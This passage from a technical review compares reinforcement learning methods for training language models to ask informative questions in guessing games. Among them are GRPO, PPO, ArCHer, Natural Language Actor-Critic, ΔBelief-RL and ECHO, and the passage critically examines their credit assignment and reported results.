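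GuessTheNumber is the environment closest to Twenty Questions. The model must find a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each wrong guess whether the target is higher or lower. The game tests information seeking without requiring the model to write good questions or interpret unreliable answers.

GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn tasks but fell behind in GuessTheNumber and Sudoku. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO giving every turn the same score, which discards the information in rewards for individual turns. The disadvantage was smaller in mathematics and question answering, where the reward is sparser. PPO had the best return in the hardest Sudoku task but did poorly in Minesweeper. They take this as evidence that a good critic is useful but hard to train reliably.

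A fairer group comparison would replay the game several times from every turn. But eight continuations from each position would produce 8⁵ = 32,768 games after only five turns. Liu and colleagues avoid this with return batch normalisation (ReBN). For each turn they calculate the discounted return from that turn on, Gₜ, and compare it with the returns from all turns of all games in the batch:

Aₜ = (Gₜ − mean(G)) / std(G)

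ReBN needs no critic or additional games, and works with any discount or reward for individual turns. It matched or beat PPO and GRPO in all eight environments, and consistently improved on plain REINFORCE, the policy gradient that uses Gₜ without normalising it.

Normalisation matters partly because raw returns may all have the same sign. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, plain REINFORCE learns nothing from failures. In LMRL-Gym's guessing games no return is positive, so plain REINFORCE would lower the probability of almost every question it tries, and would improve only if the probability of bad questions fell faster than that of good ones. Subtracting the mean return produces both positive and negative scores.

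ReBN only partly improves credit assignment. Without a discount, the winning guess in the four-game example scores +1.28 every time, whereas GRPO gives it anything from −1.41 to +1.41 depending on the earlier turns. But the perfect opening question averages −1.18, because more points can still be lost at the start. At the second turn, halving averages +0.05 and repeating −0.77, so the guesser can still learn to prefer halving. The opening's negative score has no effect on average, but in a small batch it can push the guesser away from good openings it tried. A critic that correctly estimated the value of each position would remove this error.

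Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the discount factor by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GuessTheNumber. Lower discount factors led to fewer guesses. In their sample games, the model trained with a factor of 0.9 repeatedly split the range, while the one trained with 0.999 used all ten guesses and repeated a number. Perfect binary search averages 4.86 guesses, because each guess that splits the range may also be correct. This is lower than the log₂ 50, or about 5.6, that they give as the optimal number.

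They argue that GRPO removes the incentive to finish quickly because it effectively fixes the discount factor at 1. This is true when the only reward is for a correct answer at the end. But LMRL-Gym and the Entity-Deduction Arena both give faster wins a higher score, even without a discount. GRPO can therefore train a model to ask fewer questions in these games, although it still has to identify the unnecessary ones by comparing whole games.

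## Critics that judge whole questions

A critic with accurate values could score a good opening question correctly from a single game, without comparing many games about the same target. But the critics in LMRL-Gym estimate a value for every token, so the result of a game has to pass back through every token of every question. In ArCHer, a method by Zhou and colleagues, the critic scores whole questions, while the guesser still learns token by token.

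### Two nested decision problems

ArCHer splits the game into two nested decision problems. The outer problem is the turn view described earlier, where each action is a whole question and the rewards come from the game.

The inner problem is writing a single question. Its state is the conversation plus the tokens written so far, its action is the next token, and it ends when the guesser finishes the question. The only reward comes at the end and is the critic's score for the question.

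Only the outer problem involves the oracle, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two problems need different methods. Solving the outer problem should take as few games as possible, so they train the critic by bootstrapping on stored games. The inner problem takes only computing time, so they train the guesser with a simple policy gradient. The guesser writes a question and the critic only has to score it, which also avoids searching for the best of more than 10³⁷ possible questions.

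### Training the critic on old games

The critic estimates both Q-values and state values. The Q-values learn from stored turns, each made up of a conversation s, the question a, the reward r and the next conversation s′:

minimise E[ (Q(s, a) − r − γV̄(s′))² ]

The state values learn from the Q-values:

minimise E[ (V(s) − Q̄(s, a))² ], with a written by the current guesser

The bars mark slowly changing copies, as in ILQL. The second formula keeps the stored conversation but replaces the stored question with a new question from the current guesser. V therefore measures how well the current guesser would do from that position, even if a much worse guesser played the original game.

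Bootstrapping keeps old games useful as the guesser improves, as the eight-object game shows. Suppose early guessers repeated an old question half the time when four objects were left, which gives that position a value of −2.5. The current guesser repeats a question only a tenth of the time, which raises the value to about −1.6. Early games that opened by halving the eight objects lost an average of 2.5 more points afterward, so a Monte Carlo critic trained on them would value the opening at −3.5. The bootstrapped target adds the −1 for the opening question to the current value of the four-object position, which gives about −2.6, the correct value for the current guesser.

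Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing bootstrapping with Monte Carlo targets. The critic learned faster at first, since results did not have to pass back one turn at a time, but the guesser did not improve reliably over the whole run. They also limited the Monte Carlo version to games from the three latest guessers, to keep its targets from going out of date. In another experiment, they found that training on very few recent games is unstable, so this limit may have caused part of the problem.

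To guard against overestimating values, ArCHer trains two versions of Q and V and calculates the advantage from the lower estimate of each, much as ILQL uses the lower of its two Q-values. The two versions share all but the final layers of one network, which saves memory but probably makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Training the guesser

The guesser learns from the advantage of the whole question:

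maximise E[ A(s, a) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) ]

Here aᵢ is the question's i-th token. The training program takes a stored conversation, has the guesser write a new question for it, and scores the question with the critic. The oracle never has to answer the question, so one stored game can supply any number of new questions to learn from.

In the example, the guesser with four objects left gets about +0.1 for a question that halves them and −1 for repeating a question. Neither score depends on whether the guesser's first guess at the end of the game is lucky. Group-relative methods need many games to average out that luck.

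Every token in the question gets the same score, which can be misleading when questions are long. Suppose questions in Guess My City that begin with "What" have an average advantage of +1, with +1.5 for asking about the language and +0.5 for asking about the weather. The word "weather" then gets a positive score, although "language" would have been a better continuation.

ArCHer has an optional token-level baseline that corrects this. It is another model, Ṽ, which predicts the question's advantage from the tokens written so far:

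minimise E[ Σᵢ (A(s, a) − Ṽ(s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁))² ]

The guesser then uses A − Ṽ as the score for each token. In the example, Ṽ is +1 after "What", so "language" gets +0.5 and "weather" gets −0.5. This reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction.

One round of training has the following steps:

1. The guesser plays 128 games against the oracle, and the program adds them to the store.
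2. The critic makes 50 updates on batches from the store.
3. The token-level baseline, if there is one, makes 60 updates.
4. The guesser makes 3 updates.

The guesser skips its updates for the first 20 rounds in Twenty Questions and the first 10 in Guess My City, because an untrained critic would give it meaningless scores.

### CHAI and the limits of re-ranking

Critics that score whole replies are older than ArCHer. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained one for price bargaining. They fine-tuned a language model on conversations in which pairs of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played buyer and seller, using advertisements from Craigslist. The model proposes five replies, the system combines each with five possible prices, and the critic scores every combination. The system then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the critic's score, because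 always picking the highest score made the replies too similar.

The critic's training uses the same five proposals. Its target for a stored turn is the reward plus the discounted value of the best proposal for the next turn. This keeps the target from being based on text that no seller would write. But training doesn't change the language model, so CHAI can only choose among replies that the model already tends to produce.

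This limits what even a perfect critic can achieve. If the model writes the best question with probability p, the chance that it appears among five proposals is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

which is 97 per cent for a p of 0.5, but only 5 per cent for a p of 0.01. ArCHer raises p itself, so a question that was rare at the start of training can become the usual choice.

Zhou and colleagues adapted CHAI to online learning and had it always pick the highest-scoring of five proposed questions. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse, and they suspect this was because of the frozen model. More proposals would probably have helped CHAI, but using five already made it about four times slower than ArCHer.

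### How much worse can a token-level critic be?

Zhou and colleagues also compare token-level and question-level critics mathematically. For each kind, they derive an upper bound on the average squared error of its advantages. If questions have at most L tokens, the bound for the token-level critic is larger by a factor of

γ√L

When γ is 0.95 and L is 64, the factor is 0.95 × √64 = 7.6. Eight-token questions are more typical of these games and give a factor of about 2.7.

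The factor of 7.6 comes from two opposing effects. Errors in bootstrapped values accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for whole questions. With 64 tokens per question and an equivalent discount, the horizon is about 1,250 tokens, roughly 62 times as long. But splitting a game into tokens yields 64 times as many training examples, which reduces the statistical error by a factor of √64 = 8. The net disadvantage of working with tokens is therefore 62/8, or about 7.75. With the proof's approximations, it is 7.6.

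The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- **Completeness.** If the critic's network can represent a set of values, it can also represent exactly the bootstrapped targets computed from them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network that meets this condition for tokens also meets it for whole questions, so the question-level critic needs the weaker assumption.
- **Coverage.** The data contain every position and question that the guesser might reach, and none of them is too rare compared with how often the guesser reaches it. This condition is equally demanding for both critics, because they learn from the same games.
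- **Fixed conditions.** The critic evaluates a single unchanging guesser, using independent batches of data from one distribution. In actual training, the guesser keeps changing and the store mixes games from many versions of it.

The result compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that a token-level critic will be 7.6 times worse. The factor also applies to squared error, so it corresponds to a typical error about 2.8 times larger. The proof probably favors the token-level critic, though, because it counts each token as a separate example even though the tokens of one question are closely related. The detailed version of the result in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of L^(1/4) in one term, so the ratio between the bounds can reach about 21 for 64 tokens.

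The paper's experiments do not settle the matter either, because none of them changes only the level of the critic. ArCHer also differs from PPO in its use of bootstrapping and old games. Zhou and colleagues tried token-level Q-learning with new games, but could not get it to work and left it out of their results.

### Results on the guessing games

The online experiments use GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, as the guesser and RoBERTa-base, a model designed to read text rather than write it, as the critic. The guesser is first trained to imitate the LMRL-Gym games. To save computing power, Zhou and colleagues use FLAN-T5-small as the oracle, which is much smaller than FLAN-T5-XL. In Twenty Questions, the oracle can answer "invalid question" as well as yes or no.

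ArCHer had the best final return in Twenty Questions, its ten-word version and Guess My City, ahead of CHAI, PPO and online filtered cloning. The paper plots the median of three training runs for each method but doesn't list the final returns, which makes them hard to compare with results from other papers.

The ten-word version tests whether the guesser can abandon the way of playing it imitated, because its starting model learned to play with the full list of 157 words. In a game that Zhou and colleagues present as evidence of a near-optimal binary search, the guesser takes seven questions, for a return of −6. It establishes that the object is man-made, rules out machines, tools and clothing, and then finds that it is furniture and a chair. With ten equally likely words and truthful answers, optimal play never loses more than four points, and even naming the words one by one loses only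 4.5 on average. One game is weak evidence of average performance, but this one looks more like going through a list of categories than like binary search.

In Guess My City, the trained guesser learned to open by asking which language people mainly speak in the city, one of the most informative questions in the recorded games. But some of its later questions are garbled repetitions of a city's name, so a better return in this game does not always come from better questions.

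Zhou and colleagues also varied parts of the method:

| Change to ArCHer | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the latest 48 games | Guess My City | Unstable training |
| Enlarge an already large store | Guess My City | No meaningful change |
| Add the token-level baseline | Guess My City | Much better returns |
| Use GPT-2 as the critic | Twenty Questions | Slightly slower start, then the same |
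| Train V with an expectile of 0.9, as in ILQL | Twenty Questions | Less stable training |
| Use Mistral 7B as the guesser | Ten-word version | Much faster learning |

The baseline helped in the game with the longest and most varied questions, as the "What" example suggests. The expectile probably caused problems because it makes V higher than the guesser's average result. Even an ordinary question then gets a negative advantage, and the scores no longer average to zero.

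Mistral 7B, an open model with about 70 times as many parameters as this GPT-2, could already play the ten-word game reasonably well without imitating recorded games. Zhou and colleagues trained it with ArCHer, which shows that the method can train a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not train Mistral with the other methods, so the experiment does not show whether ArCHer's lead persists at that size.

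### The offline version

Offline, no new games correct the critic's mistakes, so ArCHer changes both halves of the method. The critic uses ILQL's expectile loss, now applied to whole questions. The guesser uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of cloning in which better questions count for more:

maximise E[ exp(βA(s, a)) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) ]

Here, a is a recorded question. If β is 2, a repeated question with an advantage of −1 has 0.14 times the weight of a question with an advantage of zero. The guesser can therefore learn from the two halving questions in the recorded eight-object game and learn little from the repetition, whereas filtered cloning has to keep or discard the whole game.

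| Critic | How the guesser learns | Return in Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile (IQL) | AWR | −14.1 |
| Recorded next question (SARSA) | AWR | −14.5 |
| Expectile (IQL) | Policy gradient plus cloning | −15.3 |
| None | Filtered cloning | −15.4 |
| None | Cloning | −16.8 |
| Expectile (IQL) | Policy gradient | −20 |

The unmodified policy gradient made the guesser so much worse that it never found the object. Adding a cloning term to keep the guesser's questions close to the recorded ones prevented this, but the result was hardly better than filtered cloning.

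The SARSA critic bootstraps from the question the recorded guesser asked next, so it learns the values of the recorded play, not of better play. It still beat filtered cloning by 0.9 questions per game, and the expectile added another 0.4. Most of the gain over filtered cloning therefore came from weighting individual questions by their value, and the rest from looking for better play over several turns. The results come from 1,280 test games over five training runs, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.4, but the paper doesn't report how much the training runs differed.

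ILQL scored −14.2 in LMRL-Gym, almost the same as the best offline version of ArCHer. The two scores are not directly comparable, because cloning and filtered cloning both scored 0.8 higher in LMRL-Gym than in the ArCHer experiment. Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing power to test ILQL and Monte Carlo values in the same offline experiment. Their results show that a question-level critic can beat imitation offline, but they don't show whether it beats a token-level critic.

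### Is ArCHer 100 times more efficient?

The most striking claim in the paper is that ArCHer needs about a hundredth as much new data as PPO. In Twenty Questions, PPO took more than 100,000 samples to achieve an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Yet PPO scored −14.9 in LMRL-Gym, where Abdulhai and colleagues limited it to fewer than 100,000 samples. The two experiments differ in several ways:

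| | ArCHer paper | LMRL-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | GPT-2, about 100 million parameters | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million |
| Oracle | FLAN-T5-small | FLAN-T5-XL, according to its appendix |
| Words | 157 | 158 |
| Discount in PPO | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Games per round of PPO | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Return of plain cloning | −16.8 (offline experiment) | −16.0 |
| Return of PPO | Just above −17 | −14.9 |

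A smaller guesser and a less reliable oracle would both make the game harder, but the discount may matter even more. Zhou and colleagues describe their PPO as a token-level method. If the discount of 0.95 applies to each token, a point lost ten questions later barely counts, whereas with 0.99 it keeps about 45 per cent of its value. Since every miss carries the same penalty, a good question earns little more than a useless one when training looks only two or three questions ahead. ArCHer applies its discount of 0.95 to each question, so later penalties count for far more.

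The threshold of −17 is also very low, since plain cloning scored −16.8 in the paper's offline experiment without reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each method made a small early improvement, not how quickly it learned to play well.

ArCHer's figure of fewer than 1,000 samples is hard to reconcile with its published settings. The guesser does not change during the first 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and each round adds 128 games. If a sample is a game, the guesser would have played 2,560 games before its first update. The count may leave out these early rounds, in which case the total would be up to 3,560 games and the advantage over PPO would be closer to 28 times. Alternatively, the starting model may have been close enough to −17 to reach it by chance.

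ArCHer probably learns from fewer games than PPO. It can update the guesser after every 128 games instead of every 2,048, and its critic lets the guesser practise on old conversations without the oracle. However, the factor of 100 depends on a weak PPO run and a low threshold. ArCHer also still needs thousands of games, which Zhou and colleagues consider too many for learning directly from people, when only about 100 conversations might be available.

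### A critic that writes its judgement

ArCHer's critic can give a poor question a low score, but the score doesn't show what to ask instead, so the guesser has to find a better question by chance. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with a short text in which the critic predicts how the game will continue, judges whether the question was the best choice, and suggests an improvement if it was not.

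In one example, the hidden object is a raisin. The guesser has established that it is a fruit, not red, and common in salads, and is about to ask whether it is green. The critic predicts that the guesser will keep asking about colours, and notes that taste or size might distinguish the fruits better. The guesser then asks whether the object is common in fruit salad. This is a different kind of question, but the example doesn't show that it divides the remaining fruits more evenly.

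A single language model plays the guesser and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The critic learns by a textual form of bootstrapping:

1. The training program takes a stored question together with the oracle's answer.
2. A slowly changing copy of the model reads the answer and predicts, in a few sentences, how the rest of the game will go.
3. The copy combines the actual answer with this prediction and writes a judgement of the question.
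4. The critic learns to write the same judgement from the conversation and the question alone, before the oracle answers.

The actual answer corresponds to the reward and next state in ordinary bootstrapping, and the predicted continuation corresponds to the value V(s′). The critic is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the copy's judgements and its own, which in practice means standard fine-tuning on the copy's text. It needs only one stored turn at a time, so it can learn from old games, as ArCHer's critic does.

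To improve the guesser, the model reads the critic's judgement and writes a revised question aʳ. Training then maximises

log π(aʳ | s)

so that the guesser learns to ask the revised question straight away, without seeing the judgement. This is imitation of the model's own corrections, with no policy gradient. It can introduce questions that the guesser would almost never have written by itself, which neither CHAI's re-ranking nor ArCHer's sampling does easily.

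Hong and colleagues prove that the written judgements preserve the ranking of the true Q-values, but only under strong assumptions. One is that combining two texts is equivalent, inside the model, to adding their numerical representations, with a discount on the future. They acknowledge that such conditions are hard to ensure in practice, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

### How well the written critic works

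Their version of Twenty Questions has 1,000 objects for training and 500 different ones for testing. GPT-5 plays the oracle and decides whether the final guess is correct. The guesser earns 1 for finding the object within 20 questions and 0 otherwise, so it has no direct incentive to be quick. The table gives the percentage of test games won, averaged over three training runs:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
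|---|---|---|
| Online filtered cloning | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| PPO | 17.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| Learning from other attempts, no critic | 10.4 | 26.8 |
| Untrained written critic (NLRL) | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Trained written critic, best of several questions | 24.2 | 31.4 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, new games only | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, half stored games | 26.4 | 30.8 |

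GPT-5, prompted to play the guesser without further training, won 30.2 per cent of games. All three methods with a written critic clearly beat PPO and GRPO but hardly differ from one another. With 500 test objects, the standard error of a single win rate is about two percentage points, so leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points over natural language reinforcement learning (NLRL), an earlier method, are negligible.

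NLRL does not train its critic. Instead, it plays several extra games from the same position and has the model summarise them. In Twenty Questions, training the critic did not noticeably improve the result, but it required fewer games, as NLRL needs five times as many for each update. Revising questions also had only a small advantage over choosing the best of several. The benefits were larger in a customer-service task that combines conversation with database commands, where the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 56 per cent of retail cases, compared with 44 per cent for NLRL and 52 per cent for PPO.

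The experiment does not include ArCHer or any other method with a numerical critic for whole questions. PPO's critic scores tokens, so the lead over PPO could come from judging whole questions, from writing the judgement as text, or from learning by revision. In a separate test on the customer-service task, the predictions of a numerical critic trained on whole actions accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in retail results. Another model converted the written critic's text into a probability of success, which accounted for 33 per cent after the critic was trained and 18 per cent before. The written critic predicted less accurately, so any advantage it has must come from the advice in its text.

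When one model plays every role, training also gradually erodes its ability to follow the prompts for judging and revising, and in every run success eventually fell to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this became noticeable. An extra penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but this did little to improve the final results. ArCHer avoids the problem by keeping the critic's weights separate from the guesser's.

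## Rewarding each question by how much it narrows the answer

A critic has to learn from many games before its scores are useful. But the target is available during training, so the program can measure progress directly from the probability the guesser gives to the right answer. ΔBelief-RL, introduced in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, rewards each question by how much it raises this probability.

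After each of the oracle's answers, the program adds the words "Is the secret" to the conversation, followed by the target, and reads the probability that the guesser gives to the target's tokens. This is the belief bₜ. The signal for the question at turn t is the change in the belief's logarithm:

ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

The measurement requires only one more pass through the guesser, without a second model or any generated text. It also requires the target, so it works only in training.

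The guesser can continue "Is the secret" with "a fruit" or "larger than a book" as well as with the name of an object, so the belief is not a probability over a fixed list of objects. If the share of probability that goes to naming an object stays constant, it cancels when one belief is divided by the other. But if that share grows as the game goes on, the belief rises even when the answers add no information.

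The researchers made two checks before training. They first measured the beliefs of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Belief in the target rose during a game, and it rose faster in games that DeepSeek went on to win. The researchers then had three models sample eight questions at every turn, got an answer to each, and kept the question with the largest ΔBelief. All three models found more targets this way. But the selection uses the target, so it also favours any sampled question that happens to guess the target. The test shows that ΔBelief points towards the target, but it doesn't show that ΔBelief picks good questions for a player who cannot see the target.

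### Belief gains in the eight-object game

In the eight-object game, a perfect reasoner's belief in the target is one divided by the number of objects left. The recorded game with the repeated question then gives these gains, using natural logarithms:

| Turn | Question | Objects left | Belief in the target | ΔBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | halving | 8 → 4 | 1/8 → 1/4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | the same again | 4 → 4 | 1/4 → 1/4 | 0 |
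| 3 | halving | 4 → 2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | wrong name | 2 → 1 | 1/2 → 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | right name | target named | 1 → 1 | 0 |

The repeated question gets no reward, and a question that halves the remaining objects gets the same reward however many are left. The wrong guess at turn 4 gets as much as the right one would have, because with two objects left, either guess reveals the answer. The bad luck that lowered this game's return therefore doesn't affect these rewards.

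Larger gambles do not come out so evenly. Naming one of eight objects gains 2.08 if the name is right and only 0.13 if it is wrong. The average over all eight targets is 0.38, well below the 0.69 for halving. In general, if a share p of the equally likely objects would get the answer yes, the average gain is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is the information gain of the question and is largest when p is a half. With accurate beliefs and many different targets, ΔBelief therefore rewards informative questions on average, although in a single game it can reward a lucky one more.

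The gains also add up in a simple way. In the sum over a game, each belief except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

Σₜ ΔBeliefₜ = log b_T − log b₀

where T is the last turn. In the recorded game, this is log 1 − log(1/8) = 2.08. A perfect game of three questions has the same total, and so does a game with ten wasted questions in the middle. The total therefore contains no information about speed, and the useful information is in which turns the gains fall on.

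### What clipping at zero changes

ΔBelief-RL replaces every negative gain with zero. This makes no difference in the eight-object game, where truthful answers never rule out the target. In a real game, the guesser's belief in the target can fall. For example, if the target is an umbrella and the oracle answers that it is not usually found indoors, the guesser will probably shift its belief to other objects.

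With clipping, the total becomes

Σₜ max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) = log b_T − log b₀ + (the sum of all falls)

Suppose the guesser's belief in the target drops from 1/4 to 1/16 after one question and returns to 1/4 after the next. The unclipped gains, −1.39 and +1.39, cancel. The clipped gains are 0 and +1.39, so the guesser earns as much as it would for two halving questions, though it is no closer to the target. Clipping gives the misleading question the same zero reward as a useless one, then rewards the next question for restoring the earlier belief.

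The researchers accept this because the raw gains varied so widely in training, from about −22 to 24. A gain of 24 means the belief became about 26 billion times larger. Large negative gains outweighed the reward for winning and made training unstable. Of the five versions they compared, clipping at zero worked best. Scaling the clipped gains to a fixed range did slightly worse, and passing all gains through a tanh function, which flattens large values, did clearly worse.

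### Comparing the same turn across games

The full reward for a question is

rₜ = r_outcome + 0.1 × max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) + penalties

Every question in a won game gets an outcome reward of 2. The penalties are 1 for repeating a question, 5 for an invalid one, and a small charge for length. The guesser plays 16 games about the same target, and the program compares the rewards at each turn separately:

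Aₜ = (rₜ − mean of rₜ over the games) / (standard deviation of rₜ over the games)

This replaces the single score per game that GRPO gives. The four equally likely games used earlier to explain GRPO show the difference. All four open with a halving question and all four succeed, so only the belief gains differ. At the second turn, the scores are:

| Game | GRPO | ΔBelief at turn 2 | Turn-by-turn score |
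|---|---|---|---|
| halve, halve, right name | +1.41 | 0.69 | +1 |
| halve, halve, wrong name, right name | 0 | 0.69 | +1 |
| halve, repeat, halve, right name | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| halve, repeat, halve, wrong name, right name | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO also scores halving questions higher on average, but luck in later turns moves its scores up or down by 0.71. The turn-by-turn scores don't have this noise. At the third turn, all four questions gain 0.69, so they all score zero, including the right and wrong guesses at the name.

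This works only because each score uses the belief gain of its own turn. If it also counted later gains, as a return does, the total from turn 2 onward would be log 1 − log(1/4) = 1.39 in all four games. The repeating guesser would get the missing gain one turn later, and the difference between halving and repeating would disappear. Because the belief term ignores later gains, it doesn't reward a question for making the next one more informative, and only the outcome and the length penalty can do so.

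Another weakness is that the belief reward gives no reason to name an object once the guesser has identified it, so that incentive has to come from the other terms. In the second game, only one object is left by the fourth turn and the belief is already 1, so naming the object gains nothing. The two slower games still gain 0.69 at that turn, so the winning name scores −1.41 and the questions in the slower games score +0.71. The low score does no harm on average, because any other question at that point would also gain zero and be compared with the same two games.

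The ablations fit this: training worked best with all the terms together, and of the penalties, the one for length mattered most. The paper describes this penalty as constant for each turn, but a constant would cancel when the program compares games at the same turn. The penalty must therefore either grow with the length of the game or affect games that have already ended.

The weight of 0.1 also matters, because the belief would then have to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million in one turn to earn as much reward as winning. At a weight of 0.5, a 55-fold rise is enough, and training collapsed at that weight and above.

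### Results on Twenty Questions

The researchers took the words from a list of common English nouns and removed any that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to find in 32 games. They first trained the two Qwen3 models to imitate Gemini's fastest wins on 341 words. These 562 games contain 8,918 questions, or about 16 per game. Reinforcement learning then used 1,000 other words, with Qwen3-14B as the oracle, and the main test used 433 new ones. The table gives the percentage of games won and the percentage of words that the guesser found at least once in eight games.

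| Guesser | 1.7B: games won | 1.7B: words found | 4B: games won | 4B: words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.02 | 15.94 |
| Start model, after imitation | 9.97 | 32.03 | 13.34 | 36.87 |
| StarPO | 16.54 | 45.73 | 24.36 | 59.12 |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80 | 53.10 | 33.72 | 63.97 |

StarPO here means GRPO with one score for the whole game. Other tables list 35.65 per cent for the 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL, so its lead over StarPO is 9 or 11 percentage points, depending on the table. The standard deviations are about one point, but they measure variation across repeated tests, not repeated training runs.

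The comparison is otherwise careful. StarPO has the same rewards for winning and the same penalties, and the researchers tuned its learning rate separately. At 4B, it won 24 per cent of games with the better of two rates and 20 per cent with the other. But ΔBelief-RL differs from StarPO in two ways, because it adds the belief reward and compares games turn by turn. Repeated questions disappeared faster than with StarPO, and the researchers took this as a sign that the belief reward encourages informative questions. The turn-by-turn comparison could produce the same effect without the belief reward, because it applies the penalty for repeating to the repeated question, while StarPO spreads it over the whole game.

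The results at the two model sizes also complicate the explanation. At 4B, the belief in the target rose faster after training with ΔBelief-RL than with StarPO, as expected if the guesser had learned to ask more informative questions. At 1.7B, the belief rose at about the same rate for the start model and both trained models, although the model trained with ΔBelief-RL won two and a half times as many games as the start model. The researchers suggest that the method suits models with better calibrated beliefs, but its relative lead over StarPO was larger at 1.7B (50 per cent) than at 4B (38 per cent). Either the smaller model improved for a different reason, or the measured belief misses part of what the guesser has learned.

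At 4B, ΔBelief-RL's lead over StarPO is about half as large in words found at least once as in games won, so much of its advantage at this size comes from finding the same words more reliably. It also found more words than the start model, and it kept this lead when each guesser had 128 games per word.

The 1.7B model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which won 14 per cent of games without training on the task. But only the trained models had been trained under the rule that any mention of the target wins the game.

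### Longer games and other tasks

Training games stopped after 20 turns. When the researchers allowed 50, the 4B model's lead over StarPO grew to 26 percentage points. This suggests that its questions stay useful past the 20 turns used in training, while StarPO's guesser more often runs out of new ones.

The researchers also tested the models, without further training, on three tasks from PAPRIKA. ΔBelief-RL won more often than StarPO on all of them:

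| Task | Lead at 1.7B, percentage points | Lead at 4B, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Murder mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |

Guess My City is the most informative of these for question asking. The program rejects turns that contain several questions or name several cities, so a guesser cannot win by putting several guesses in one turn. In one published example, ΔBelief-RL's guesser finds Ujjain, India, in nine questions, while StarPO's takes sixteen. StarPO's guesser goes through the Indian states one at a time. The oracle's seventh answer places the city in central India near the river Kshipra, on which Ujjain stands, but the guesser asks about five more wrong states before it reaches the right one. ΔBelief-RL's guesser first asks about the kind of city and its religious importance, then also tries states one by one. It names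 Ujjain only after the oracle mentions the city's best-known temple, so its shorter game is partly due to that generous answer.

The largest leads are harder to interpret. A murder mystery has at most five suspects and 20 turns, and a wrong accusation does not end the game. A guesser could win by accusing the suspects one by one, so a higher success rate may reflect being quicker to accuse.

In a fourth task, the model asks a simulated user about their preferences before answering a request, and ΔBelief-RL improved the graded answers by up to 15 per cent. Such requests have many good answers, and the researchers note that training on beliefs about a single reference answer could make a model's replies to them less varied.

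### ECHO and exact beliefs

A token probability only estimates what the guesser can infer. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game in which a program can calculate this exactly. The oracle, GPT-4o-mini, holds a secret number from 1 to 100. The guesser has ten turns to ask about properties such as whether the number is even or above 50, and addresses each question to one of five "arms" that cover different kinds of property. After every answer, the program removes the numbers that no longer fit. All numbers are equally likely at the start, so if the answers are true, the remaining numbers are also equally likely. The guesser succeeds when only the secret number is left.

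The main reward is the share of candidates that a question eliminates:

r = (candidates before − candidates after) / candidates before

If a share p of the candidates would get the answer yes, the average is 2p(1 − p), which is also largest for an even split. The table compares this reward with ΔBelief for four questions about eight equally likely objects:

| Split | Average ΔBelief | ΔBelief, target in the smaller group | Average share eliminated | Share eliminated, target in the smaller group |
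|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.38 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Both rewards rank the questions in the same order, but ΔBelief gives more weight to lucky guesses. ECHO's reward is the share of objects eliminated, which can never exceed 1, while the largest possible ΔBelief grows with the number of objects. Naming the right object out of 100 earns 4.6 in ΔBelief, nearly seven times as much as halving the candidates, but only about twice as much in ECHO's reward. ECHO therefore has less need to clip its reward or give it a small weight.

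ECHO compares games turn by turn, as ΔBelief-RL does, but it gives the reward for solving the game only to the question that solves it. Earlier questions get credit only for the candidates they eliminate immediately. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate, because games at the same turn can have different candidates left. Measuring eliminations as a share of the remaining candidates helps, since a question that splits them evenly earns a half whether 80 or eight remain.

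### What the theorem says about whole-game credit

Nath and colleagues also prove a two-part theorem about why questions need their own credit. One part uses a game with a hidden string of d bits, in which the player sees the next bit only by repeating the one just revealed. A player who uses the answers always succeeds, while one who chooses by turn number alone succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. This shows that answers can be essential, but it has little bearing on GRPO, which also trains guessers that read the answers.

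The part about credit concerns any score φ(G) that depends only on the total return G. Let A be the true advantage of a question. The smallest possible average squared error of such a score is

E[ Var(A | G) ]

This is the variance of the advantage that remains once the return is known, and it is positive whenever good and bad questions can lead to the same return.

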